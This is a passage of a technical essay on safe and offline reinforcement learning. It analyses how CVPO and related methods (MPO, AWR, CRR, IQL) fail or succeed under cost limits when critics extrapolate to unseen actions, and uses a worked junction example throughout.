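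Users tend to set a cost limit for a whole episode, but $Q_c$ discounts future costs, so the method also needs to convert the limit to a discounted one. Liu and colleagues convert it by assuming that a violation is equally likely at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes a limit of about 2.5 on $Q_c$. The conversion is only approximate if costs come in bursts.

### When no permitted q is safe enough

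The exact solution exists only if some distribution inside the trust region meets the cost limit, which is a form of *Slater's condition*. In the worked example, the policy's cost of 3.1 is barely over the limit, so a small shift in probability is enough to meet it. Suppose instead that the policy cuts across nine times in ten and splits the other runs evenly. Its expected cost is 9.25, and the nearest distribution that meets the limit has a KL divergence of about 1.65. With $\varepsilon_E=0.1$, every permitted $q$ exceeds the limit, so the multiplier $\lambda$ grows without bound and the E-step optimizes only for lower cost.

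Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the M-step a smaller trust region than the E-step. If a policy meets the limit and the next M-step goes badly, the earlier policy is still inside the trust region of the following E-step, so at least one acceptable $q$ remains. For Gaussian policies and small trust regions, they show that an M-step threshold below an eighth of the E-step's is enough to tolerate two bad updates in a row. They say this protects against both noisy Q-values and bad fitting. The protection against noisy Q-values is limited, because the E-step checks the limit with the learned $Q_c$, which may be too low.

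### Continuous actions and the M-step

CVPO cannot list every action for a robot with continuous controls, such as joint torques, so it samples $K$ actions in each state of the batch and computes both Q-values for each one. It replaces the averages over $\pi_i$ in the dual function with averages over these samples. This gives each state $K$ weights, which are higher for actions with a higher combined value.

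Sampling regularly produces unlikely actions. If the policy cuts across with probability 0.1, ten samples have a 65% chance of including that action at least once. The critics then have to score it, which becomes the central difficulty when the agent cannot collect new data.

The M-step is the same weighted supervised learning as in MPO, with separate KL limits for the mean and the spread of a Gaussian policy. Such a policy cannot reproduce every $q$. On the number line used earlier, where going slowly is 1 and going fast is 2, a Gaussian fitted to the $q$ in the second table is centred at about 1.5, a speed to which $q$ gives no probability. A medium speed is probably harmless at the junction, but averaging between passing a pedestrian on the left and on the right would mean driving into the pedestrian.

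The M-step also contains no cost constraint, so the fitted policy can exceed the limit even if $q$ meets it. Liu and colleagues bound the excess. If the old policy meets the limit, the new one satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{i+1})\le d+\frac{(1-\gamma)+\gamma\sqrt{2\varepsilon_M}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta_c,$$

where $\varepsilon_M$ is the M-step's threshold. The quantity $\delta_c$ compares taking one action from the new policy with taking one from the old, and is the largest resulting change in expected cost in any state. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_M=0.01$, the fraction is about 1,500. An error of only 0.01 in the worst state would therefore allow an excess of 15, five times the limit at the junction. The bound is a good argument for small updates but too loose to certify a policy.

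### What CVPO claims over Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods alternately adjust the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$, and each adjustment changes the other's optimization problem. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes how this can lead to oscillation. Once the policy is within the limit, the multiplier falls, reward dominates the objective and the policy exceeds the limit again. A poor choice of step size for $\lambda$ can therefore make training unstable.

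CVPO recomputes $\lambda$ from scratch in every E-step by solving a convex problem. The policy network then trains towards a fixed target instead of an objective whose penalty keeps changing. Liu and colleagues claim four advantages for this design:

- more stable training
- an optimal $q$ within the cost limit at each E-step
- a lower bound $\mathcal{J}$ that never decreases, as long as Slater's condition holds
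- efficient reuse of old data

The first claim needs to be tested by experiment. The optimality claim holds when the critics are exact, but CVPO needs an accurate cost estimate just as Lagrangian methods do. Liu and colleagues say that estimating future violations better is an important topic for further work. They also acknowledge that the method is slow to compute because it solves an optimisation problem for every batch.

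### The online experiments

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated robot tasks and averaged the training curves over ten random seeds. In the simplest task, a car earns more reward for driving fast near the edge of a circle and incurs a cost of 1 when it leaves a marked safety zone. In two Goal tasks, a point-shaped robot or a car has to reach a series of buttons without hitting fixed obstacles or pressing the wrong button. Two Button tasks add moving obstacles.

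The off-policy baselines, SAC-Lag, DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag, use a Lagrange multiplier, here with a controller that keeps it steadier than the plain update does. The on-policy baselines, CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, have a cost limit. TRPO without a limit served as a reference for how much reward was available.

CVPO kept to the cost limit better than the off-policy baselines while earning high rewards. This comparison is the best test of the inference step because the methods used the same network sizes and cost-critic training rule, and differed mainly in how they improved the policy. CVPO also earned about as much reward as unconstrained TRPO. It incurred 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations than its competitors in reaching the same reward.

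That last figure comes from the comparison with on-policy methods, which discard their data after each update. They therefore need far more runs and have more chances to violate the limit, so much of the advantage could come from reusing data rather than from inference. The figure is also based on violations during training, so it does not mean that the finished policy is 100 times safer.

Over the last fifth of training, at least three-quarters of CVPO's measured costs were below the limit. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that CVPO satisfies the constraint in each state instead of only on average, but total costs per episode cannot show what happened in individual states, and the E-step itself averages over a batch.

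Without the KL limit in the M-step, the policy broke the cost limit on the car's Button task and earned little reward on the other two tasks tested. The method therefore needs this trust region as well as the exact E-step.

To save computing time, Liu and colleagues used easier tasks than the standard versions. They lengthened the simulation's time step, shortened the episodes and fixed the positions of goals and obstacles, which the original software places at random in every episode. They made the same changes for all the methods, so the ranking is fair for these tasks. They warn that CVPO may need different settings and much longer training on the original tasks.

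Later comparisons are more mixed. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) found that CVPO did better than PPO-Lag and CPO on tasks with several robot bodies and a cost limit of 25 per episode. Each method had 5 million training steps, though a fixed number of steps again favours a method that reuses its data. Wu and colleagues compared CVPO and other baselines with their own off-policy method, which adds the safety margin and quadratic penalty described earlier to a Lagrangian method. They report that their method reached the same reward as the baselines with fewer samples and fewer violations. A Lagrangian method with these two additions could thus compete with CVPO, even when both could collect new data.

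## Why do inference-based methods fail on a fixed dataset?

Each round of CVPO, as Liu and colleagues tested it online, starts by completing 20 runs with the current policy and adding them to the replay buffer. It then draws 300 steps from the buffer, updates both critics, computes $q$ in the E-step and fits the policy network to $q$ in the M-step. To train offline, one fills the buffer with $\mathcal{D}$ and deletes the line that collects the 20 runs, and the rest of the program runs as before without any warning.

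The deleted line, though, supplied the runs that corrected the critics. A robot that cuts across one time in ten has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs, so a single round would usually add evidence of what cutting across actually earns and costs. Without those runs, the critics' errors go uncorrected, and the remaining steps pass them on to the policy. Guan and colleagues, who adapted CVPO's inference to offline data, note that the E-step gives the right distribution only if both Q-values are accurate.

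In the junction example, the policy again goes slowly, goes fast and cuts across with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with $\eta=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Both critics are exact for the two recorded actions but wrong for cutting across, which is not in the dataset. For that action, the reward critic gives 9 instead of 2 and the cost critic gives 1 instead of 10.

### Where the unseen actions come from

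The E-step keeps only the states from the 300 recorded steps and samples new actions from the current policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues present this as a strength of MPO because the algorithm can compare many actions in the same state without further interaction, which makes its estimates much less noisy.

Drawing more actions is an advantage online. On a fixed dataset, some of the scores are extrapolations, and drawing more actions only averages those extrapolations more precisely. It also raises the chance that at least one sampled action has a badly inflated score. Such actions are common early in training, when a Gaussian policy typically still spreads its probability widely.

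### An error in the exponent

The E-step weights each action by the exponential of its combined value divided by the temperature. Suppose the critics overrate one action's combined value by $e$ and are exact for all the others. If $q$ is the share the action would get with correct critics, its actual share $\hat q$ satisfies

$$\frac{\hat q}{1-\hat q}=\exp\left(\frac{e}{\eta}\right)\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

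The error $e$ therefore multiplies the action's odds (its probability divided by the total probability of all other actions) by $\exp(e/\eta)$. For cutting across, $e$ is $7+0.5\times 9=11.5$, so the odds are multiplied by $\exp(5.75)$, or about 314.

| Action | $\pi$ | Estimated $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ | Exponential weight | $q$ with exact critics | $q$ with wrong critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
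| Go fast | 0.4 | 4 | 7.39 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Cut across | 0.1 | 8.5 | 70.1 | 0.004 | 0.55 |

With exact critics, this E-step almost eliminated cutting across, but now it makes cutting across the most likely action. The new distribution has an estimated cost of about 1.7, under the limit of 3, but its true cost is about 6.6. Its true reward is 3.4, compared with 5.0 for the distribution from exact critics. Always going slowly would earn more than 3.4, at a cost of 1.

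The factor by which an error multiplies an action's odds depends heavily on the temperature $\eta$. The same error of 11.5 would multiply the odds by about 3 at $\eta=10$ and by almost 100,000 at $\eta=1$. Errors that average zero still raise the odds on average. If the error in an action's combined value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 7, half of the errors reduce the action's odds, but the average factor at $\eta=2$ is about 457. When the E-step scores many sampled actions, the few with the largest positive errors can take most of the weight.

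A method that always took the action with the highest combined value would do even worse here, because it would cut across every time. Exponential weighting is milder than plain maximisation in a single step, but how much milder depends on $\eta$, which CVPO calculates from the same wrong values.

### A cost limit that holds only on paper

CVPO finds $\eta$ and $\lambda$ by minimising the dual function. With exact critics and a trust region of 0.1, the threshold Guan and colleagues use, this minimisation gave a temperature $\eta$ of 2.5, a multiplier $\lambda$ of 0.10 and a true cost of exactly 3.

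With the wrong critics, the multiplier drops to zero. The best distribution inside the trust region has an estimated cost of 2.3, so the cost limit appears to be met without a penalty. That distribution assigns probabilities of about 0.33, 0.44 and 0.23 to going slowly, going fast and cutting across. Its true cost is 4.4. The solver optimized correctly, but it used the wrong cost for cutting across.

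The temperature rises to about 3.9 because the inflated reward estimate would otherwise push $q$ out of the trust region. With $\lambda$ at zero, only the reward error of 7 affects the odds, and at this higher temperature it multiplies them by about 6 instead of 314.

That protection is weaker when a batch contains many states, because the trust region limits the average divergence over the batch. Suppose all actions have the same estimated value in nine states out of ten, so $q$ stays equal to $\pi$ there. If the tenth state is the junction, the entire allowance is available there, and the divergence can reach 1. A single E-step then raises the probability of cutting across from 10% to about 66%.

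### From the policy back to the critics

The M-step then fits the policy network to $q$, which puts more than half of its weight on an action that no robot ever took.

A Gaussian policy can make this worse by putting probability on actions beyond the one that caused the error. On the number line used earlier, going slowly is 1, going fast is 2 and cutting across is 3.5. A Gaussian fitted to the starting policy has less than 1% of its probability above 3.5. Fitted to the new $q$, it is centred at about 2.6 and has about 19% of its probability above 3.5, so the next E-step will sample actions even further from the data. If the reward critic's estimates keep rising along the same straight line, an action at 4.5 has an estimated value of 11, higher than the estimate of 9 that caused the original error. The M-step's trust region slows this drift but doesn't change its direction.

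The new policy also changes the critics' training targets, which contain the average Q-value of the actions it would take next. For the last step before the junction, that average has changed as follows:

| Average at the junction | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| True reward | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Estimated cost | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| True cost | 3.1 | 6.6 |

The targets therefore move in the opposite direction from the true values, even for a step that may appear thousands of times in the data. The next E-step uses critics trained on these targets.

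MPO's critic uses a more elaborate target called Retrace, which follows a recorded run for several steps and corrects the critic's predictions where they differ from what happened. At the junction, every recorded robot went slowly or fast, and the critic already predicts those results correctly on average, so the corrections average zero and the inflated value of cutting across stays in the target. Retrace also needs the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each recorded action. Abdolmaleki and colleagues store these probabilities in the replay buffer, but an offline learner usually has to estimate them.

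### A trust region that moves

The trust region stops $q$ from moving far from the current policy in a single update. But each M-step produces a new policy, and the next trust region surrounds that one, so the changes can accumulate. The table shows three updates, each with a KL divergence of 0.1 from the previous policy, with $\lambda$ held at 0.5 and an M-step that reproduces $q$ exactly.

| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
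|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cutting across | 10% | 26% | 46% | 68% |
| Estimated reward | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| True reward | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Estimated cost | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| True cost | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

According to the critics, reward would rise and cost would fall with every update. After five updates, the robot would cut across about 99% of the time. If the dual function set $\lambda$, the multiplier would be zero throughout. The probability of cutting across would then rise a little more slowly, to 23%, 42% and 63%, because going fast also becomes more attractive when cost is not penalized.

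If the trust region had stayed around the first policy, the probability could never have risen above about 26%. The threshold of 0.1 limits how far the policy moves in each update, but nothing limits how far it moves in total or how far it gets from the data.

The error also affects earlier decisions, such as the choice at the fork between the ten-step corridor to the junction and the other branch, which is worth 7. After a fourth update, once the critic's estimates reflect the updated policy, entering the corridor has an estimated value of 7.7 and looks like the better choice, although its true value is by then only about 2.2.

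A smaller threshold only delays the problem. At 0.0001, the policy would need about 90 updates instead of three to cut across 68% of the time, but the offline training curves that Guan and colleagues plot end at between about 14,000 and 30,000 steps. Guan and colleagues also varied the threshold in VOCE, which uses more cautious critics. Too small a value slowed learning and could reduce performance, while large values could make training unstable.

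### What happens to the guarantees

The guarantees that Liu and colleagues prove for CVPO depend on assumptions that do not hold here, so none of this contradicts them. The E-step treats the Q-values as constants and finds the best $q$ for them. When the critics are wrong, that $q$ is optimal for the wrong Q-values.

The guarantee of steady improvement is that the lower bound $\mathcal{J}$ never decreases. In the three updates above, the policy equals $q$ after each M-step, so the divergence term is zero and $\mathcal{J}$ equals the expected reward. The critic's estimate of this reward rises from 5.3 to 7.8, as guaranteed, while the true value falls from 4.6 to 3.0.

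This guarantee also requires Slater's condition, which says that some distribution inside the trust region meets the cost limit. By the cost critic's estimates, many distributions do, since even a robot that always cut across would have a cost of only 1. But after the third update, the nearest distribution that actually meets the limit has a KL divergence of about 0.74 from the policy, more than seven times the threshold. Correcting the cost critic at that point would leave the next E-step with no acceptable solution, and $\lambda$ would grow without bound.

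The bound on cost after an M-step does not apply here because it assumes that the old policy meets the cost limit. The starting policy's estimated cost of 2.2 is within the limit, but its true cost is 3.1, which exceeds it. The bound also depends on $\delta_c$, the largest change in expected cost in any state. In the first update, the true cost at the junction rises by about 1.3, while the critic's estimate falls by about 0.1. Calculating $\delta_c$ from the critic would therefore make the bound far too low.

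CVPO's protection against bad updates is also weaker on a fixed dataset. Liu and colleagues say disturbances such as noisy Q-values "may happen occasionally", and recovery is plausible if the errors differ from one round to the next. But when the data is fixed, the error for cutting across favours the same action in every round.

### Estimates treated as facts

More accurate critics would prevent this failure, but they would not resolve the objection that *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* raises against Levine's tutorial. The tutorial's approach bases the probability of success on expected reward and does not account for *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that more data could remove. MPO and CVPO also base the probability of success on an exponential of reward, so the same objection applies.

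The paper's main example has 100 actions, one of which has an uncertain reward. The first earns 1, the second earns either 2 or −2 with equal probability, and the other 98 earn slightly less than 1. The second action's reward is fixed once the task begins, so a single attempt reveals it. An agent with many rounds ahead should try the second action at once and keep choosing it if it earns 2.

The second action has a 50% chance of being the best one, and none of the last 98 can be. But the second action's expected reward is 0, so if the E-step starts from equal probabilities with a temperature of 1, it gives that action a probability of about 0.4% and the last 98 almost 99% between them. These probabilities bear no relation to what the agent should believe about which actions are optimal, even though they look like the result of calculating that.

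*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) extends the argument to multi-step decisions. In its example, an agent can walk along a chain of states, with a tiny penalty per step, or leave at any point. The reward at the far end is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A method that ignores uncertainty leaves with probability one half in each state, so the number of attempts it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain. For a chain of 20 states, it needs on the order of a million attempts.

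The best plan is either to go all the way or to leave at once. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the best policy would reach a given state and take a given action there. An agent that has taken one step along the chain can only be following the best policy if the final reward is 1, so it keeps going. With this rule, the agent reaches the end after two attempts on average.

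In most problems, nobody can compute this probability exactly. Their method, VAPOR, approximates it with a convex optimisation problem. When the agent knows how actions change the state but is unsure of the rewards, VAPOR chooses visiting probabilities $x(s,a)$ to maximise

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\left(\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]+\sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log x(s,a)}\right),$$

where the sum also runs over time steps and $\sigma(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty about the reward. The second term is a bonus for uncertain actions. In the chain example, VAPOR goes straight to the end on the first attempt. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* proposes a related repair called K-learning, which the paper describes as a small modification of the original framework.

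Both papers concern agents that explore, and VAPOR's bonus is harmful on a fixed dataset. Suppose a learner correctly estimates the expected reward for cutting across as 2, with an uncertainty of 7. At a visiting probability of 0.1, the bonus is about 15, so the learner values the action at 17. One attempt online would provide evidence against that value, but offline the bonus would never shrink, and the policy would move towards cutting across even though the estimated reward was correct.

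The objection therefore needs some adjustment for offline learning. A policy that will not learn anything more gains nothing from an informative experiment, and if its only aim is a high expected reward, it can reasonably rank actions by their expected values. At the junction, however, the value of 9 comes from extending a straight line, and a learner that accounted for its own uncertainty would have no reason to settle on that number. The E-step nevertheless uses it as if it were an expected value.

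### CVPO on recorded data

Guan and colleagues tested CVPO directly on a fixed dataset. They trained it on Point-Button, the point-shaped robot's version of the Button task described earlier, and compared it with SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag, averaging the results over more than three random seeds. None of the four methods learned a high-reward policy or reliably kept to the cost limit.

The dataset contained good behaviour. According to the caption, it was safe and high in reward, although according to the appendix only 80% of the trajectories met the cost limit. The four methods earned rewards around or below zero, while recorded runs on this task earned roughly 15 to 40.

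According to their appendix, Guan and colleagues trained CVPO online to collect their data, then filtered the trajectories to get the desired share of safe ones. So the same kind of update worked when the agent could test its own choices. This resembles the earlier experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, in which two agents trained on the same data but only the one that had collected it learned well. The comparison is looser here because the offline agent trained on filtered data, not on all of the online agent's experience.

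Guan and colleagues also tested four offline methods without a cost limit, including BCQ and BEAR, on data containing only safe trajectories. These methods earned high rewards but did not stay safe. All four have some protection against unseen actions, which CVPO and the three Lagrangian methods lack, so their higher rewards are consistent with extrapolation having caused the others' low rewards. However, the comparison is confounded because the two groups trained on different data and only one had to respect a cost limit.

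The test covers one task and comes from a paper that introduces a competing method. It shows only rewards and costs, so it cannot confirm that the critics overestimated the value of unseen actions or that the E-step amplified the error. The experiments by Siegel and colleagues are more informative about MPO, which has no cost limit.

The three Lagrangian methods also fail, even though they do not compute a variational distribution. Like CVPO, they train their critics on the policy's own actions and then use those critics to improve the policy. Inference is therefore not the only cause of failure, and it may not even make the failure worse. CVPO's exponential weighting and the limit it checks against its own estimates may add to the problem, but its trust region slows the policy's drift. To find out which effect is larger, one could give CVPO and a Lagrangian method the same pair of faulty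 critics and the same starting policy, then measure the true reward and cost of the resulting policies.

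## Does keeping the inference close to recorded behaviour solve it?

CVPO's E-step reweights the current policy, so its trust region follows the policy wherever it goes. The simplest repair puts the behaviour policy $\beta$ where the current policy stood:

$$q(a\mid s)\propto\beta(a\mid s)\exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

An action with zero probability under $\beta$ then has zero probability under $q$, whatever the critics predict for it. Suppose the recorded robots went slowly 55% of the time and fast 45%. With the same wrong critics as before, $\eta=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the new $q$ goes slowly 49% of the time and fast 51%. Its true reward is 5.0 and its true cost is 2.5. The reward critic still predicts 9 for cutting across, but nothing uses that prediction, and the targets for earlier steps include only the two recorded actions. Since $\beta$ stays the same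 from round to round, the policy also can't move away from the data through a series of small permitted steps.

Since $\beta$ is unknown, the learner has to fit a model of it to the record or find a way to do without one.

### MPO with a behaviour prior

Siegel and colleagues took the first route with MPO. They train a network, the *behaviour prior*, to predict the recorded actions. For each state in the batch, they draw 20 actions from this prior, weight them by $\exp(Q_r/\eta)$ and fit the policy to the weighted actions. The KL limit in the E-step now applies to the distance from the prior. They keep a second limit on how far the policy network can move in one update.

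A plain behaviour prior imitates failures as closely as successes. The second version, the *advantage-weighted prior*, therefore learns from only some of the recorded steps. For each step, it adds the rewards over a short recorded stretch to the critic's value for the state at the end. The prior copies the action only if this total is at least the current policy's value in the starting state. Nearly everything passes this filter early in training, but the filter gets stricter as the policy improves, until only the best stretches are left.

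Siegel and colleagues generated the test data with MPO. For four simulated walking and running tasks, they ran MPO online five times, then trained offline on the first 10,000 episodes of each run. They did the same for a simulated robot arm that learned seven tasks at once, from reaching for a block to stacking it on another and moving away. The table gives average returns near the end of offline training.

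| Task | Plain MPO | With behaviour prior | With advantage-weighted prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 496 | 892 | 907 |
| Hopper | 599 | 454 | 539 |
| Quadruped | 466 | 711 | 787 |
| Walker | 892 | 818 | 843 |
| Arm: reach | 178 | 178 | 182 |
| Arm: stack | 18 | 87 | 110 |
| Arm: full task | 0.2 | 54 | 78 |

Plain MPO collapses on the hard arm tasks, as the argument about unseen actions predicts. But it has the best score of the three on the hopper and the walker, even though Siegel and colleagues count the hopper among its failures because learning was unstable. One plausible reason is that complete training runs include many poor early attempts, so the data cover many bad actions as well as good ones. This would fit Kumar and colleagues' earlier finding that ordinary methods often do well on data from a random policy. Data from careful human operators would cover far fewer bad actions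 and so give much less protection.

The arm results also show that a poor prior doesn't have to lead to a poor policy. A policy that copied the data scored 3.5 on the full task, while MPO with that policy as its prior scored 54. On a real arm, the advantage-weighted version relearned all seven tasks in under 12 hours from about two weeks of stored experience.

None of these tasks had a cost limit. Instead, a fixed rule kept the arm gentle by ending an episode if the force on the wrist exceeded 20 newtons. When there is a cost limit, filtering the prior by reward alone can make the limit impossible to meet. At the junction, such a filter would soon discard going slowly, which earns a reward of 4, because going fast earns 6. The prior would then contain only going fast, which has a cost of 4, so no $q$ built on it could meet the limit of 3.

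### Weighting the recorded actions

The second route needs no model of $\beta$, because the recorded actions are already samples from it. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the policy by

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

The *advantage* $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the average in that state. This formula is behaviour cloning in which good actions count for more. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes it as the solution of a policy improvement problem with a KL limit around the behaviour policy, so its target is the same $q$ as in the earlier formula. But cutting across never enters the sum, because no entry in $\mathcal{D}$ contains it.

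AWR computes the advantage from the return that a recorded run actually achieved, so it favours actions that turned out well by luck. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two options. The first gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always gives 0.9. If two-thirds of the data come from the first option, AWR prefers that option at every temperature, because the runs that yielded 1 get the largest weights.

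Under a cost limit, the same flaw favours risky actions that happened not to cause an accident. Take the version of the junction where a fast run has a cost of 0 half the time and 8 otherwise, and apply AWR to reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\eta=1$. Weights based on single outcomes make the robot go fast about 84% of the time, at an expected cost of 3.5. Weights based on exact Q-values give 57% and a cost of 2.7. The robot exceeds the limit here without taking any unseen action. The problem persists in newer work. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) weights each action by how much the value rises from one recorded state to the next, and acknowledges that this is too optimistic when outcomes depend partly on chance.

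*Critic-regularised regression* (CRR) instead uses a learned critic, whose estimates average over chance outcomes. Wang and colleagues derive it from MPO's improvement step, with the policy that generated the data as the prior. Its weights can be exponential, as in the formula above, or binary, with 1 for recorded actions whose estimated advantage is positive and 0 for the rest. AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic), which Nair and colleagues developed at about the same time, matches CRR with exponential weights when both train offline, as *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022) also notes.

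Wang and colleagues prove that CRR keeps to recorded actions if it stores a separate entry for every state and action. With networks, unseen actions can still affect it, because the critic's targets and the average that the advantage subtracts both use actions sampled from the policy. Suppose the policy network cuts across a little more than 5% of the time and splits the rest evenly between going slowly and going fast. With the wrong critics, the policy's average combined value is then above 4. Going slowly is worth 3.5 and going fast 4, so both seem worse than average, and the binary filter rejects every recorded action at the junction.

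The results on nine simulated control tasks resemble those of Siegel and colleagues. D4PG, an off-policy method with no protection against unseen actions, did about as well as CRR on several of the easier tasks. On the three hardest tasks, D4PG scored 154, 71 and 1, while exponential CRR scored 625, 387 and 586, and behaviour cloning scored 385, 324 and 382.

A constrained form, C-CRR, replaces reward with the combined value $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the estimated cost. It can find the best permissible policy at the junction. With exact values for the two recorded actions and $\eta=1$, a $\lambda$ of about 0.37 makes the robot go fast in two runs out of three. But staying with recorded actions doesn't correct errors in their estimated cost. If the cost critic is one unit too low for both actions, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the true cost rises to about 3.6.

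### Never asking about unseen actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, suspected that keeping the policy near the data might not be enough to stop extrapolation. Their method, *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), keeps the policy out of the critic's training altogether. One network, $V$, estimates how good a state is from the recorded actions alone:

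$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}\left(Q(s,a)<V(s)\right)\right|\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.5$ this is ordinary least squares, and $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. A larger $\tau$ penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best recorded action. The solution is called an *expectile*. A second network fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r+\gamma V(s')$ by ordinary least squares, so that a lucky transition is not mistaken for a good action. IQL extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression only after fitting both $V$ and $Q$.

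If 55% of passages are slow and 45% are fast, $V$ at the junction is 4.9 for $\tau=0.5$, 5.76 for $\tau=0.9$ and 5.98 for $\tau=0.99$, and it can never exceed 6. At $\tau=0.9$, the estimated value of entering the ten-step corridor is about 5.2, compared with 8.1 from the earlier critic, so a robot at the fork correctly chooses the branch worth 7.

Kostrikov and colleagues distinguish IQL from one-step methods such as AWR, which estimate the value of the behaviour policy and improve on it once. They report that one-step methods do very poorly on maze tasks where the learner must join parts of different runs. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, agree that one-step methods are stable but limited. They also prove, under assumptions such as deterministic transitions, that a method that lowers the values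 of unseen actions produces the same policy as a one-step method when its penalty has weight 1.

IQL has no cost limit, and adding one is hard because the cost critic has to describe the same policy as the reward critic. This brings back the dependence on a policy that IQL was designed to avoid. The obvious method, taking a high expectile for reward and a low one for cost, does not meet this requirement. At the junction, $\tau=0.9$ for reward and 0.1 for cost give a reward of 5.76 and a cost of 1.25. No policy achieves both, because that reward would require going fast 88% of the time and that cost would require going fast 8% of the time.

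### A small leak

Returning to the first route, a fitted model of $\beta$ rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the model says (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) for going slowly, going fast and cutting across. With $\eta=2$, $\lambda=0.5$ and the wrong critics, the E-step gives this:

| Action | Model of $\beta$ | Exponential weight | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.55 | 5.75 | 0.44 |
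| Go fast | 0.44 | 7.39 | 0.46 |
| Cut across | 0.01 | 70.1 | 0.10 |

The model's error of one percentage point has become a 10% chance of cutting across. The true cost is about 3.3, over the limit of 3, but the estimated cost is 2.4. Given that estimate, CVPO's update would lower $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, the estimated cost is 2.9 and the true cost is 3.5.

This is still far better than the moving trust region, under which the robot ended up cutting across almost every time. With a fixed anchor, the share stays at 10% as long as the critics' values for the three actions don't change. But the result depends on the size of the leak, which is very hard to check. If the leak were 0.5% instead of 1%, the true cost would be about 2.9 and the policy would be acceptable. The result also depends on the temperature. At $\eta=5$ the robot would cut across less than 3% of the time, and at $\eta=1$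 more than half the time.

Sampling makes the leak vary from one set of actions to the next. When the algorithm samples 20 actions per state, as Siegel and colleagues do, 82% of the sets sampled at the junction contain no action that cuts across. If a set contains one, that action typically gets more than a third of the weight.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far trained policies strayed from recorded behaviour. They marked out the region that should contain 95% of a cloned policy's actions, then calculated the share of each policy's actions that fell outside it. This was 6.8% for cloning itself, 16.8% for a method that maximises the critic's value while imitating the data, and 31.3% for a version of CRR. The actions outside also tended to have higher estimated values, which suggests that the critic's estimates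 led the policies there. The CRR figure somewhat overstates the danger, because an action outside the region may be a rare recorded one, and CRR is meant to find good rare actions.

In Lin and colleagues' own remedy, a cloned policy proposes $N$ actions and the critic picks the best, without the policy ever being trained on the critic's values. On a simulated block-moving task with an IQL critic, the success rate was 5% with one proposal, 69% with two and 77% with four, but fell to 62% with 32. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to unseen actions among the proposals that get inflated values. The same problem occurs in the junction example. If the cloned policy has a 1% chance of proposing cutting across, that action appears among four proposals 4% of the time and among 32 proposals 28% of the time, and the wrong critics choose it whenever it appears.

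### How close is close enough?

A limit on the KL divergence guards against such leaks more safely if it applies to each state separately. If the junction were the only state, a threshold of 0.1 around the leaky model would keep the probability of cutting across to about 8%. But Siegel and colleagues average the divergence over the states in the data, as CVPO does, so the policy can again diverge more at the junction by diverging less in states where the choice of action makes no difference. If the junction is one state in 50, the divergence there can reach 5, and cutting across every time requires only 4.6.

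Poor data, however, require a larger threshold. Suppose only 5% of the recorded robots went fast. A threshold of 0.1 then lets the new policy go fast at most 17% of the time, for a reward of about 4.3 instead of the best mixture's $5\tfrac{1}{3}$. Reaching that mixture requires a threshold of about 1.4, which, with a leak of 1%, would also allow the robot to cut across 45% of the time. No single threshold allows the useful departure from the data while excluding the dangerous one, because KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on their effects.

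Rare good actions can be enough if the method can identify them. Lin and colleagues used a cloned policy that succeeded on a puzzle task 1% of the time alone and 87% of the time when a critic chose among its proposed actions. But they acknowledge that the critic can't choose an action the policy doesn't propose, which limits how well the method can perform.

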